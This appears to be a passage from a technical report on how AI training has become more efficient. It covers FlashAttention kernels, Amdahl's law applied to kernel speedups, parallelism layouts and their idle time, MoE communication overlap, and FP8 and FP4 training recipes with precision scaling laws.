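In the backward pass, shared memory is the bottleneck. Its traffic would take 3,328 cycles per block, compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications, so version 4 keeps more intermediate results in a new memory attached to the matrix circuits. The kernel reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, 71% of peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, at the time. The team's blog post on *FlashAttention-4* reports that newer versions of cuDNN incorporate many of the same techniques and run at a similar speed.

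*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) removes the corrections altogether for attention in which every token can attend to every other, by replacing the running maximum with a constant chosen in advance. It also uses a rougher approximation for the exponentials. The resulting kernel reached 1,787 TFLOP/s on a B200, compared with 1,583 for version 4 on the same test.

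| Kernel | Chip | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740, later 840 | 75%, later 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Fixed-shift kernel (September 2026) | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, the best speed rose sevenfold. The chips' peak speed rose by the same factor, so utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, hardly changed. Much of the engineers' work went into keeping utilization from falling as the chips changed. FlashAttention-2's utilization halved when it moved from the A100 to the H100, and some of the H100's matrix instructions don't run on Blackwell chips such as the B200.

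These figures are also best cases. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, and they often train on texts much shorter than the 32,768 tokens that gave the highest speeds. In tests by Stashuk and colleagues, version 4's causal forward pass reached 61% of peak at 8,192 tokens and 32% at 1,024. Its causal backward pass reached 52% and 22% at the same lengths. Their own kernel was 11.7% faster than version 4 without causal attention but only 3.1% faster with it, and its causal forward pass was slightly slower than version 4's. Their kernel was also less precise. Its largest relative error in one of the gradients, the corrections that the backward pass calculates, was about six times version 4's.

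Little idle time remains in some of these kernels. In a profile of the new kernel's unrestricted forward pass, the matrix circuits were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing the remaining gaps would raise its speed by only 3.7%. Yet in a benchmark with the same 750-watt power limit, the kernel averaged about 1,130 TFLOP/s, half the advertised peak, probably because the power limit slowed the chip's clock. Better software can do little about that. *AVO* (2026) describes AI agents that search for further improvements to attention kernels.

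### From a faster kernel to a faster run

A kernel speeds up only its own part of the training step. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole run is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law. For an attention kernel that becomes three times as fast, it gives:

| Attention's share of time before | Speedup of the whole run | Attention's share of time after | Speedup if attention took no time |
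|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 4% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 13% | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 33% | 2.50 |

If attention takes a tenth of training time, making its kernel three times as fast speeds up training by 7%. Each improvement also leaves less time for the next one to save. If attention starts at 30% of the time, a second threefold speedup makes the run only another 9% faster. Version 4 is 1.3 times as fast as the older cuDNN, which adds about 2% to training speed when attention takes 10% of the time.

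Attention's share of FLOP grows with the length of the text. For a dense model with a width (D) of 8,192, the ratio of attention to other arithmetic is T / (8D), where T is the number of tokens. Attention therefore accounts for 10%, 30% and 60% of FLOP at about 7,000, 28,000 and 98,000 tokens. Its share of time is higher because it usually runs less efficiently than large matrix multiplications.

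Dao measured the effect on complete training steps, using a model with 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s:

| Length of texts | Without FlashAttention (TFLOP/s per GPU) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Speedup from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.8 |

Running Amdahl's law backward shows how much time attention had been taking. A faster attention kernel can't save more time than attention used, so if nothing else changed, attention had taken at least 27% of each step with the shorter texts and at least 64% with the longer ones. Before FlashAttention, moving from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens made each token about 2.5 times as expensive in GPU time. With version 2, it added only about 20%. (Both figures assume the shape of GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers and a width of 2,560.)

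The speed of 225 TFLOP/s corresponds to an MFU of 72%. Dao calculated this with the usual formula, which counts attention between all pairs of tokens, although a causal model needs only about half of the pairs and the kernel skips most of the rest. Counting only the necessary half would lower the MFU to about 60%. The speedups in the table don't depend on which pairs are counted.

### Fusing other operations

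The last layer of a language model has the same problem as attention. It calculates a score for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text, and the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) then uses these scores to calculate the model's probability for the correct token. Dong and Chang (2025), in *From Projection to Prediction*, fused the two steps with the same kind of running maximum and sum, so the full table of scores never reaches main memory. In their largest test, with 32,768 positions and a vocabulary of 262,144, fusing them cut the time on a GB200 from 96.5 to 53.6 milliseconds and memory use from 72.5 GB to 2.3 GB.

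The multiplication in that test needs 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so utilization rose from about 29% to 53% of the chip's 16-bit peak. In the smallest test, with 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 32,768, the time fell only from 0.73 to 0.69 milliseconds. The memory savings may matter more than the speedup, because a developer with 70 GB to spare can store intermediate results that the chips would otherwise recalculate.

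Smaller operations can have much larger speedups. Motif Technologies' *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes a fused kernel for PolyNorm, an operation that combines normalization with the model's activation function (the nonlinear step between matrix multiplications). On an H200, the kernel's forward pass was 30 times as fast, and its backward pass 44 times as fast, as a direct implementation in PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI. But PyTorch can also fuse operations automatically, and the kernel was only 1.5 times as fast as that version in the forward pass and 4.8 times as fast in the backward pass. The larger speedups are mostly due to the slowness of unfused code, which few developers would use to train a large model. The report gives no speedup for the whole training run, so the kernel's contribution to it is unknown.

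### CUDA graphs and MoE training

Normally a CPU starts the kernels one by one. If they are short, the GPU can finish each before the next arrives, leaving it idle in between. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernels that the GPU can run without the CPU starting each one.

MoE models were hard to record in this way. The model's router decides which experts handle each token, so the sizes of the next matrices depend on results that exist only on the GPU. The CPU had to wait for those results before starting the next kernels. In a June 2026 account of its latest MLPerf results, Nvidia describes kernels that read the sizes directly from GPU memory, and a way to manage memory without the CPU. These changes made it possible to record a whole training step as one graph. They also removed small variations in CPU timing, which can cause growing delays when more than 2,000 GPUs wait for one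 another. The graphs need extra memory, which is easier to spare on the GB300 than on the older GB200.

The graphs and new fused kernels together made training more than 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter MoE from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 93% faster for OpenAI's much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Each kernel takes a fixed time to start, so these delays probably took up a much larger share of the smaller model's training time. The 93% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the largest training runs could gain.

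Nvidia also fused several small operations in the router and switched them from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which made the router's kernels five times as fast. Together with similar work on the software that sends tokens to their experts, this sped up DeepSeek-V3's training by 5%. By Amdahl's law, the router's kernels previously took at most about 6% of training time.

Over three months, improvements to Nvidia's software raised DeepSeek-V3's training speed on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, a gain of 27%. If the gains from the graphs, fusions and router all came in that period, they compound to about 13%, roughly half of the total. Most of the rest came from 8-bit attention, better overlap of communication with arithmetic, and a more even division of the model among the GPUs.

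## Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Faster kernels speed up the work on each chip, but a large model doesn't fit on one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, adds up the memory needed to train Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. Parameters take about 810 GB, gradients 1,620 GB, the optimizer's records 4,860 GB, and intermediate results 5,575 GB. The total would fill 161 H100s with 80 GB each. Even with enough memory, one chip would be far too slow. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU, would need 288 years to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

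Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, and utilization depends largely on how much of the resulting traffic overlaps with arithmetic.

### Five kinds of parallelism

| Kind | What it divides | What the chips exchange | Can arithmetic hide the traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch; each group of chips has its own copy of the model | Gradients, once per step | Mostly |
| Tensor | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Partly, if software splits the multiplications into smaller pieces |
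| Pipeline | The layers | Intermediate results, between neighboring groups of layers | Mostly, but chips wait at the start and end of each step |
| Context | The text | Keys and values for attention | Often, because they can arrive block by block |
| Expert | The experts of an MoE | Tokens, to their experts and back | Only with other work, such as another part of the batch |

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different texts, and the copies then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the chips can send the last layer's gradients while they work on earlier layers. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this a weak dependency, because the next calculation doesn't need the data being sent.

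In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by its own part of a matrix, and the chips must add up their partial results before the next operation can start. This happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. By the formulas of Narayanan and colleagues, when eight GPUs share 12 layers, each exchanges about 42 times as much data as a pipeline passes between neighbors. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where links are 5 to 10 times faster than between servers.

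Context parallelism splits a long text across chips. The chips pass keys and values around a ring, and each works on one block while the next arrives. With causal attention, later parts of the text need more work than earlier ones, so some chips wait unless the work is divided evenly.

Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Every mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, then sends the results back. Each of these two steps is an all-to-all exchange, so one forward pass through DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 MoE layers, takes 116 exchanges.

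Large runs combine several of these methods. For example, eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages spread one copy of a model over 64 GPUs, so 192 copies use 12,288 GPUs.

### Idle time in a pipeline

A pipeline divides the layers into p stages and the batch into m micro-batches. While the second stage works on the first micro-batch, the first stage can start on the second. Suppose each stage takes time t for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch. Each stage then works for m × t in total. But later stages must wait for the first micro-batch to reach them, and earlier stages must wait for the last one to come back, which adds (p − 1) × t. The whole step takes (m + p − 1) × t, so:

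idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives (p − 1) / m. They also reduce the idle time by giving each chip several smaller groups of layers. A chip might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. With v groups per chip, the waiting time falls by a factor of v, but the chips pass on results v times as often. For eight stages, the idle share is:

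| Micro-batches | One group of layers per chip | Four groups per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | 18% |
| 32 | 18% | 5% |
| 128 | 5% | 1% |

Newer schedules fill some of the remaining gaps by splitting the backward pass in two. The previous stage needs only the error passed back to it, so a chip can calculate that first and calculate the corrections to its own parameters later, when it would otherwise be idle.

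The formula assumes that all stages take the same amount of time. In DeepSeek-V3, the first and last layers differ from the rest, so giving each stage the same number of layers doesn't give it the same amount of work. According to its June 2026 account of its MLPerf results, Nvidia divided the model more carefully and used 8-bit arithmetic in the final layer. These changes reduced the imbalance between stages to less than 1% and made training 4% faster.

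### Saving memory to save time

Memory limits which of these arrangements a developer can use. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives a formula for the intermediate results of one layer in 16-bit precision:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the length of the text in tokens, b the number of texts in a micro-batch, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. For GPT-3, the second term in the bracket is 80. A single text of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB over 96 layers.

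The 80 comes from the attention scores and weights. The paper's method, selective recomputation, discards only these, which saves 70% of the memory and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic. FlashAttention saves much the same memory inside its kernel. Combined with dividing more of the other results among the chips, selective recomputation reduces this memory about fivefold.

In a test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the forward and backward passes took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation, 27.2 with full recomputation and 20.3 with the new methods. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%.

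The optimizer's records can also be split across chips. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient another 2, and the optimizer's records for it 12. Plain data parallelism stores all 16 bytes in every copy of the model. *ZeRO* (2019) divides the optimizer's records among the copies. With 64 copies of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, this reduces the memory per GPU from 120 GB to 31.4 GB. Each GPU updates its own share of the parameters and sends the result to the others.

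Developers can use the freed memory to run larger micro-batches, recompute less, or split the model into fewer pieces. Chips with more memory allow the same changes. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia used eight pipeline stages on H100s but only four on GB200s, which have 192 GB each.

### From Megatron-LM to MegaScale

*Megatron-LM* (2019) used tensor parallelism to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed of a single-GPU baseline. The baseline reached 30% of peak, so the 512 GPUs averaged about 23%.

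By 2021, Narayanan and colleagues had added pipeline parallelism and could run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 52% of peak. A 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs reached only 44%. Utilization rose with cluster size in these runs because the model and the batch grew too, which gave each GPU larger matrices to multiply. But these percentages count the operations spent on full recomputation, which MFU excludes, so the trillion-parameter model's MFU was only about 39%. For three of the smaller models, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates an MFU of 34–35%, compared with the original figures of 43–45%.

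Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, describe the system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built on top of Megatron-LM. On 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% MFU, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM with the same batch size. That made training 1.34 times as fast. A test on 256 GPUs shows where the gains came from:

| Changes, each added to those above | MFU |
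|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 47.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward parts run side by side; each token attends only to nearby ones | 53.3% |
| Communication overlaps with arithmetic | 59.5% |
| Faster kernels, data loading and other fixes | 62.3% |
| Different optimizer, with three times the batch size | 65.3% |

Only the changes in the third and fourth rows leave the model and the training method unaltered, and together they made training 17% faster. All the changes combined made it 37% faster. The rest of the gain is useful only if the altered model learns as much from each token as the original. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter model and found similar training losses, but about half of the rise in MFU still came from changes that an analyst might reasonably classify as algorithmic.

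### Training mixtures of experts

MoE models make communication harder to hide behind computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so it must be spread across many chips, each of which does relatively little arithmetic.

*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2025) found that communication took 32% of the training time for one of ByteDance's models on H100-generation GPUs. The paper's system uses expert parallelism within each server instead of Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. It trained a 352-billion-parameter MoE on 1,440 GPUs 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Its MFU was about 28%, which implies about 15% for the baseline. That baseline was a months-old version of Megatron-LM that split already small experts into even smaller matrices. In tests on a single server, changing only the parallelism raised MFU by 15–33%, so some of the 1.88-fold gain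 came from replacing a layout poorly suited to MoE models.

Jin and colleagues also derive a condition for hiding an expert's traffic behind its own arithmetic:

1.5 × expert width × bandwidth / peak throughput > 1

An expert's width is the size of its inner layer. The number of experts cancels out. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and can exchange 400 GB per second within a server. An expert must therefore be at least about 1,650 numbers wide. Over a network link of 50 GB per second, the minimum is about 13,200.

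When experts are too small for this, the chips need other work to do while tokens travel between them. Nvidia's Megatron Core software overlaps the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips can do arithmetic for one while sending the other's tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, all-to-all communication initially took 40–60% of training time. Faster communication kernels cut this to 30–40%, and overlap reduced the time that arithmetic spent waiting for communication to less than 5%.

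Communication slows computation even when the two overlap. The communication kernels occupy 20 of each H100's 132 processing units, and matrix multiplications become roughly 20% less efficient. The test on 1,024 H100s reached 368 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 37% of the 16-bit peak, even though some of the work used 8-bit arithmetic. It also forced the router to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts. In real training the loads are uneven, and chips with less popular experts have to wait.

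The GB200 connects 72 GPUs with fast links, which reduces the initial share of all-to-all communication to around 20%. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that further work on the overlap had hidden nearly all of this communication during the steady part of each step, for a gain of 8%. CUDA graphs removed the CPU delays that the overlap had introduced. Together with the better-balanced pipeline, this made DeepSeek-V3's training about 12% faster.

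### Why utilization tends to fall as clusters grow

If the batch stays the same size, adding chips leaves each with less work. In MegaScale's tests with a batch of 6,144 texts, going from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs cut each GPU's work per step from 4,096 tokens to 1,024, and MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2%. Each copy of the model also had fewer micro-batches, 32 instead of 128 if each was a single text. With six groups of layers per GPU, the pipeline formula then gives a rise in the idle share from 0.9% to 3.5%, which explains about two-fifths of the fall in MFU. Much of the rest probably came from communication, since the gradients were as large as before but each GPU had only a quarter as much arithmetic to do while they were being sent.

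A larger batch would restore the balance, but only up to a point. Averaging over more texts makes each update more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly helps and the model needs more tokens to reach the same performance, so training becomes less efficient even though MFU may rise.

Using more chips also makes it more likely that a slow one will delay the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that a few machines consistently took about 10% longer than the others to do the same calculations, and that removing them raised MFU by about 0.7%.

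Studies disagree about how large these effects are. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report that Llama 3.1 405B held an MFU of about 54% in BF16 as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 H100s. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, found steep losses at similar scales:

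| Test | Batch | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 175B | Fixed | 3,072 to 12,288 | MFU from 59.1% to 55.2% |
| Jin and colleagues, 352B MoE | Fixed | Up to 1,440 | MFU from 32.5% to 27.9% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7B | Fixed at 32 texts | 16 to 256 | MFU from 40% to under 15% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7B | Grows with cluster | 128 to 2,048 | Speed per GPU down 37% |
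| Patel and Nishball, 70B | Grows with cluster | 64 to 2,048 | MFU from 54.5% to 53.7% |
| Patel and Nishball, 405B | Grows with cluster | 576 to 2,304 | MFU about 54% throughout |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in setup. The 37% loss occurred with fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the parameters among all the GPUs, so each GPU has to collect them from the others before using them. These exchanges slow down as the number of GPUs grows. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised the speed by 53%, which would recover nearly all of the loss if both figures refer to the same setup. The fall to under 15% came from a batch so small that there were eight GPUs for every text. But Fernandez and colleagues also report losses of more than 30% between 512 and 2,048 GPUs with larger fixed batches, so the problem isn't limited to very small batches.

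The stable 54% is evidence only about clusters of up to about 2,300 GPUs whose batch size can grow with the cluster. Meta trained the same model on about 16,000 H100s at 41% utilization, which fell to 38% when it moved to texts of 131,072 tokens and needed context parallelism across 16 servers. Some of the gap from 54% may be due to scale, but the benchmark also used newer software and a different cluster. Nvidia reports that DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

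Faster chips make it harder to overlap communication with computation, even in a cluster of the same size. Fernandez and colleagues ran the same workload on A100s and H100s, using the best layout for each, and MFU fell from 60% on the A100s to 41% on the H100s. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but the links between chips within a server are only 50% faster. Each H100 still did about 2.2 times as much useful work as an A100.

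### Runs that better parallelism makes possible

Utilization figures don't show whether a run could have happened at all with older methods. Narayanan and colleagues compared fully sharded data parallelism with their combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, for a GPT-3-sized model and 300 billion tokens:

| A100s | Fully sharded: TFLOP/s per GPU | Days | Combined: TFLOP/s per GPU | Days |
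|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 | 153 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 74 | 149 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 | 141 | 23 |

With the fully sharded method, the last 768 GPUs saved no time, so no sensible developer would have paid for them. The combined method made it worthwhile to use all 1,536. Yet someone who compared only the runs that made economic sense would see utilization go from 46% of peak on 384 GPUs to 45% on 1,536, and might conclude that parallelism had contributed nothing. (The fully sharded method can also be combined with tensor parallelism, so the comparison overstates its limits.)

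This benefit appears in the compute identity as a larger number of chips. Expanding MegaScale from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs lowered its utilization by about 7% in relative terms, but it cut the estimated time to train on 300 billion tokens from 6.5 days to 1.75.

Parallelism has therefore probably contributed more to AI progress than utilization figures indicate. How much more is hard to estimate, because larger runs also needed money, chips and fast networks, and without better parallelism developers might have trained smaller models for longer. Analysts who measure the growth of training compute from the number of chips have already counted the benefit, so they would count it twice if they added a separate multiplier for parallelism.

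## Low-precision arithmetic

Developers can also speed up training by storing numbers in fewer bits. An H100's peak is about 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8, twice its peak in BF16. But a shorter format rounds more coarsely, so the model may learn less from each token. The gain from low precision is therefore the time saved by faster arithmetic minus any extra time needed to make up for the rounding.

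### How the formats represent numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent specifies a power of two, so its length determines how large or small a number can be. The mantissa specifies a point between that power of two and the next, so its length determines the precision. A format name like E4M3 means 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Nearest value to 5.3 |
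|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 5 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 5.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Circuits that multiply shorter mantissas take up less space, so a chip can hold more of them. Shorter numbers also take fewer bytes, so memory and network links can carry more of them per second. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that FP8 multiplications run twice as fast as BF16 on Blackwell chips. FP4 multiplications run four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

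### Limiting the rounding errors

FP4 can represent only 15 values, from −6 to 6, while the numbers in a neural network can be thousandths or hundreds. Software therefore divides each block of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, a block has 16 numbers, and the scale factor makes the largest of them equal to 6. If the largest is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005. A value of 0.012 then becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.010. Values between −0.00125 and 0.00125 become zero.

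One unusually large number can therefore cause the small ones in its block to be rounded to zero, and smaller blocks reduce how many numbers are affected. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. In the example, it would have to round the scale factor of 0.005 up to 0.0078. The largest number would then become 3.84, and the format's top value of 6 would go unused. NVFP4 stores its scale factors in FP8, with another 32-bit factor for the whole matrix, so each number takes about 4.5 bits in total.

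Rounding also matters when the chip adds up the products in a matrix multiplication. A running total with too few bits loses small products, so chips use more bits for the total than for the numbers they multiply.

Developers also use short formats only where the model can tolerate them. Training changes parameters by tiny amounts, and BF16 numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to one of them has no effect. Developers usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, apply the updates to it, and make a short-format copy for the multiplications.

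### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

DeepSeek described an influential FP8 recipe in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The recipe used a separate scale factor for every 128 consecutive numbers in a token's intermediate results and for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. These small groups reduced the range that the format had to cover, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 throughout, including in the backward pass, where earlier recipes had used E5M2.

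DeepSeek's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. After every 128 products, DeepSeek's kernel therefore moved the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose circuits, applied the scale factors there, and added the result to a 32-bit total. Meanwhile, another group of threads kept the matrix circuits busy.

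DeepSeek ran the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, in FP8. It kept attention, normalization, the router, and the model's input and output layers in 16 or 32 bits. It also sent tokens to their experts in FP8, which roughly halved that part of the traffic between chips.

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two smaller models, the larger with about 230 billion parameters, on around a trillion tokens each. The training loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run's, which is about as much as two BF16 runs would differ from each other, so any harm from 8-bit training was too small to measure reliably.

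### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe combines four techniques:

- **Some layers stay in BF16.** Training diverged (the loss rose instead of falling) when every linear layer used FP4. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly the last layers.
- **A Hadamard transform spreads out large values.** It mixes each group of 16 numbers by adding and subtracting them. With a group of four, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4), which is easier to round. Software transforms both inputs of a multiplication, so the transforms cancel out in the product.
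- **Parameters share scale factors in 16 × 16 squares.** The backward pass reads the parameter matrix in the other direction. If the blocks were rows, the same parameter could round to different values in the two passes.
- **Gradients round randomly.** A value of 2.4 becomes 2 with 60% probability and 3 with 40%, so the errors average out over many steps instead of pushing the model in one direction.

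Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with this recipe and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% and 62.62%), but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduces the loss gap.

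In 2026, Nvidia used the recipe for a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an MoE with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training raised the loss, Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. The gap might be larger for a model trained entirely in BF16, because the copies started from parameters produced by 4-bit training.

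The run diverged twice. A different shortcut caused the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens. Engineers had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits to speed up communication. Some of these gradients came from auxiliary parts of the model with a very low weight, and BF16 rounded away most of their contribution. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums.

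The cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, is unknown. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, so rounding in FP4 was probably not the immediate cause, though earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Nvidia returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early, and shortened the planned run. Such lost work reduces the savings from a faster format.

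In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested several newer techniques together, including one that avoids biased gradients while adding less noise than random rounding. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap to BF16 was 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter MoE and 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model. The older recipe's gaps were 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points larger. Even with the newer techniques, the dense model diverged after 300 billion tokens if all layers used FP4. The ranking of the recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first.

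Short tests are weak evidence that a format is safe for a long run. For its June 2026 MLPerf results, Nvidia used 8-bit inputs for all the multiplications in DeepSeek-V3's attention, which developers had usually left in 16 bits, and reported no loss of quality. But the fastest run of the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took about two minutes on 8,192 GPUs. Even at Nvidia's best published speed per GPU, a run of that length would process only about 6 billion tokens.

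### Why faster runs can show lower utilization

In December 2024, Patel and Nishball's benchmark of GPT-3 on 128 H100s reached an MFU of 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. The FP8 run looks less efficient, but its MFU is a share of a peak twice as high:

- BF16: 54% of 989 is 534 TFLOP/s.
- FP8: 39.5% of 1,979 is 782 TFLOP/s.

So the FP8 run was 1.46 times as fast, which Patel and Nishball's cost figures support. At $1.42 per GPU-hour and 54.2 cents per million tokens, each GPU processed about 728 tokens per second in FP8, or about 785 TFLOP/s. Energy use fell almost exactly in proportion to running time, from 3.63 to 2.46 joules per token.

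MFU fell because only part of the work became twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, a run would speed up 1.46-fold if 63% of its BF16 time halved and the rest stayed the same. Normalization, attention and much of the communication still use longer formats, and converting numbers to FP8 takes time. In DeepSeek's implementation, the chip had to read intermediate results from main memory, write them back in FP8, and read them again for the multiplication.

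BF16-equivalent utilization avoids the problem by dividing the achieved FLOP/s by the 16-bit peak, whatever format the run used. For the FP8 run it is 782 / 989, or 79%. Patel and Nishball's other H100 benchmarks show the same pattern:

| Model | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 | BF16-equivalent utilization in FP8 | Speedup from FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 2,048 GPUs | 53.7% | 35.5% | 71% | 1.32 |
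| GPT-3 175B, 128 GPUs | 54% | 39.5% | 79% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, up to 2,304 GPUs | 54% | 43% | 86% | 1.59 |

The larger models gained more, probably because large matrix multiplications took up more of their training time. The same conversion helps with newer chips. Nvidia's specification for its GB300 racks implies dense peaks of about 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU for 8-bit arithmetic and 2,500 for 16-bit. Nvidia reached 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU with DeepSeek-V3, which is 33% of the 8-bit peak but 66% of the 16-bit peak.

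BF16-equivalent utilization measures speed relative to the chip's BF16 peak, so a lower-precision run can exceed 100%. On a GB200, an FP4 run would reach 100% at 25% of the FP4 peak. The metric doesn't show whether the model learned as much from each operation as it would have in BF16.

### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits to measure how much they lose from rounding. They found that a model trained in low precision performs like a smaller one:

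N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P / γ))³

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, N_eff the effective number, P the number of bits and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and γ reflects how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because parameters, intermediate results and attention each lose some precision. Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits halves the compute.

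They fitted the same value for α and β. With equal exponents, the lowest loss a developer can reach on a given budget depends only on N_eff × D. This gives a simple rule, provided the developer chooses the best model size for each format:

net gain = speedup × N_eff / N

The table applies the rule with their detailed constants, which differ for the three parts of the model, and compares each format with 16 bits:

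| Bits | Ideal speedup | N_eff / N | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Under this law, 8-bit training is worthwhile, but 4-bit training is worse than 16-bit training even if it runs four times as fast. Kumar and colleagues estimate that 7 to 8 bits is optimal. With the actual speedup of 1.46 times from the GPT-3 benchmark, the net gain from 8-bit training would be only about 1.22 times.

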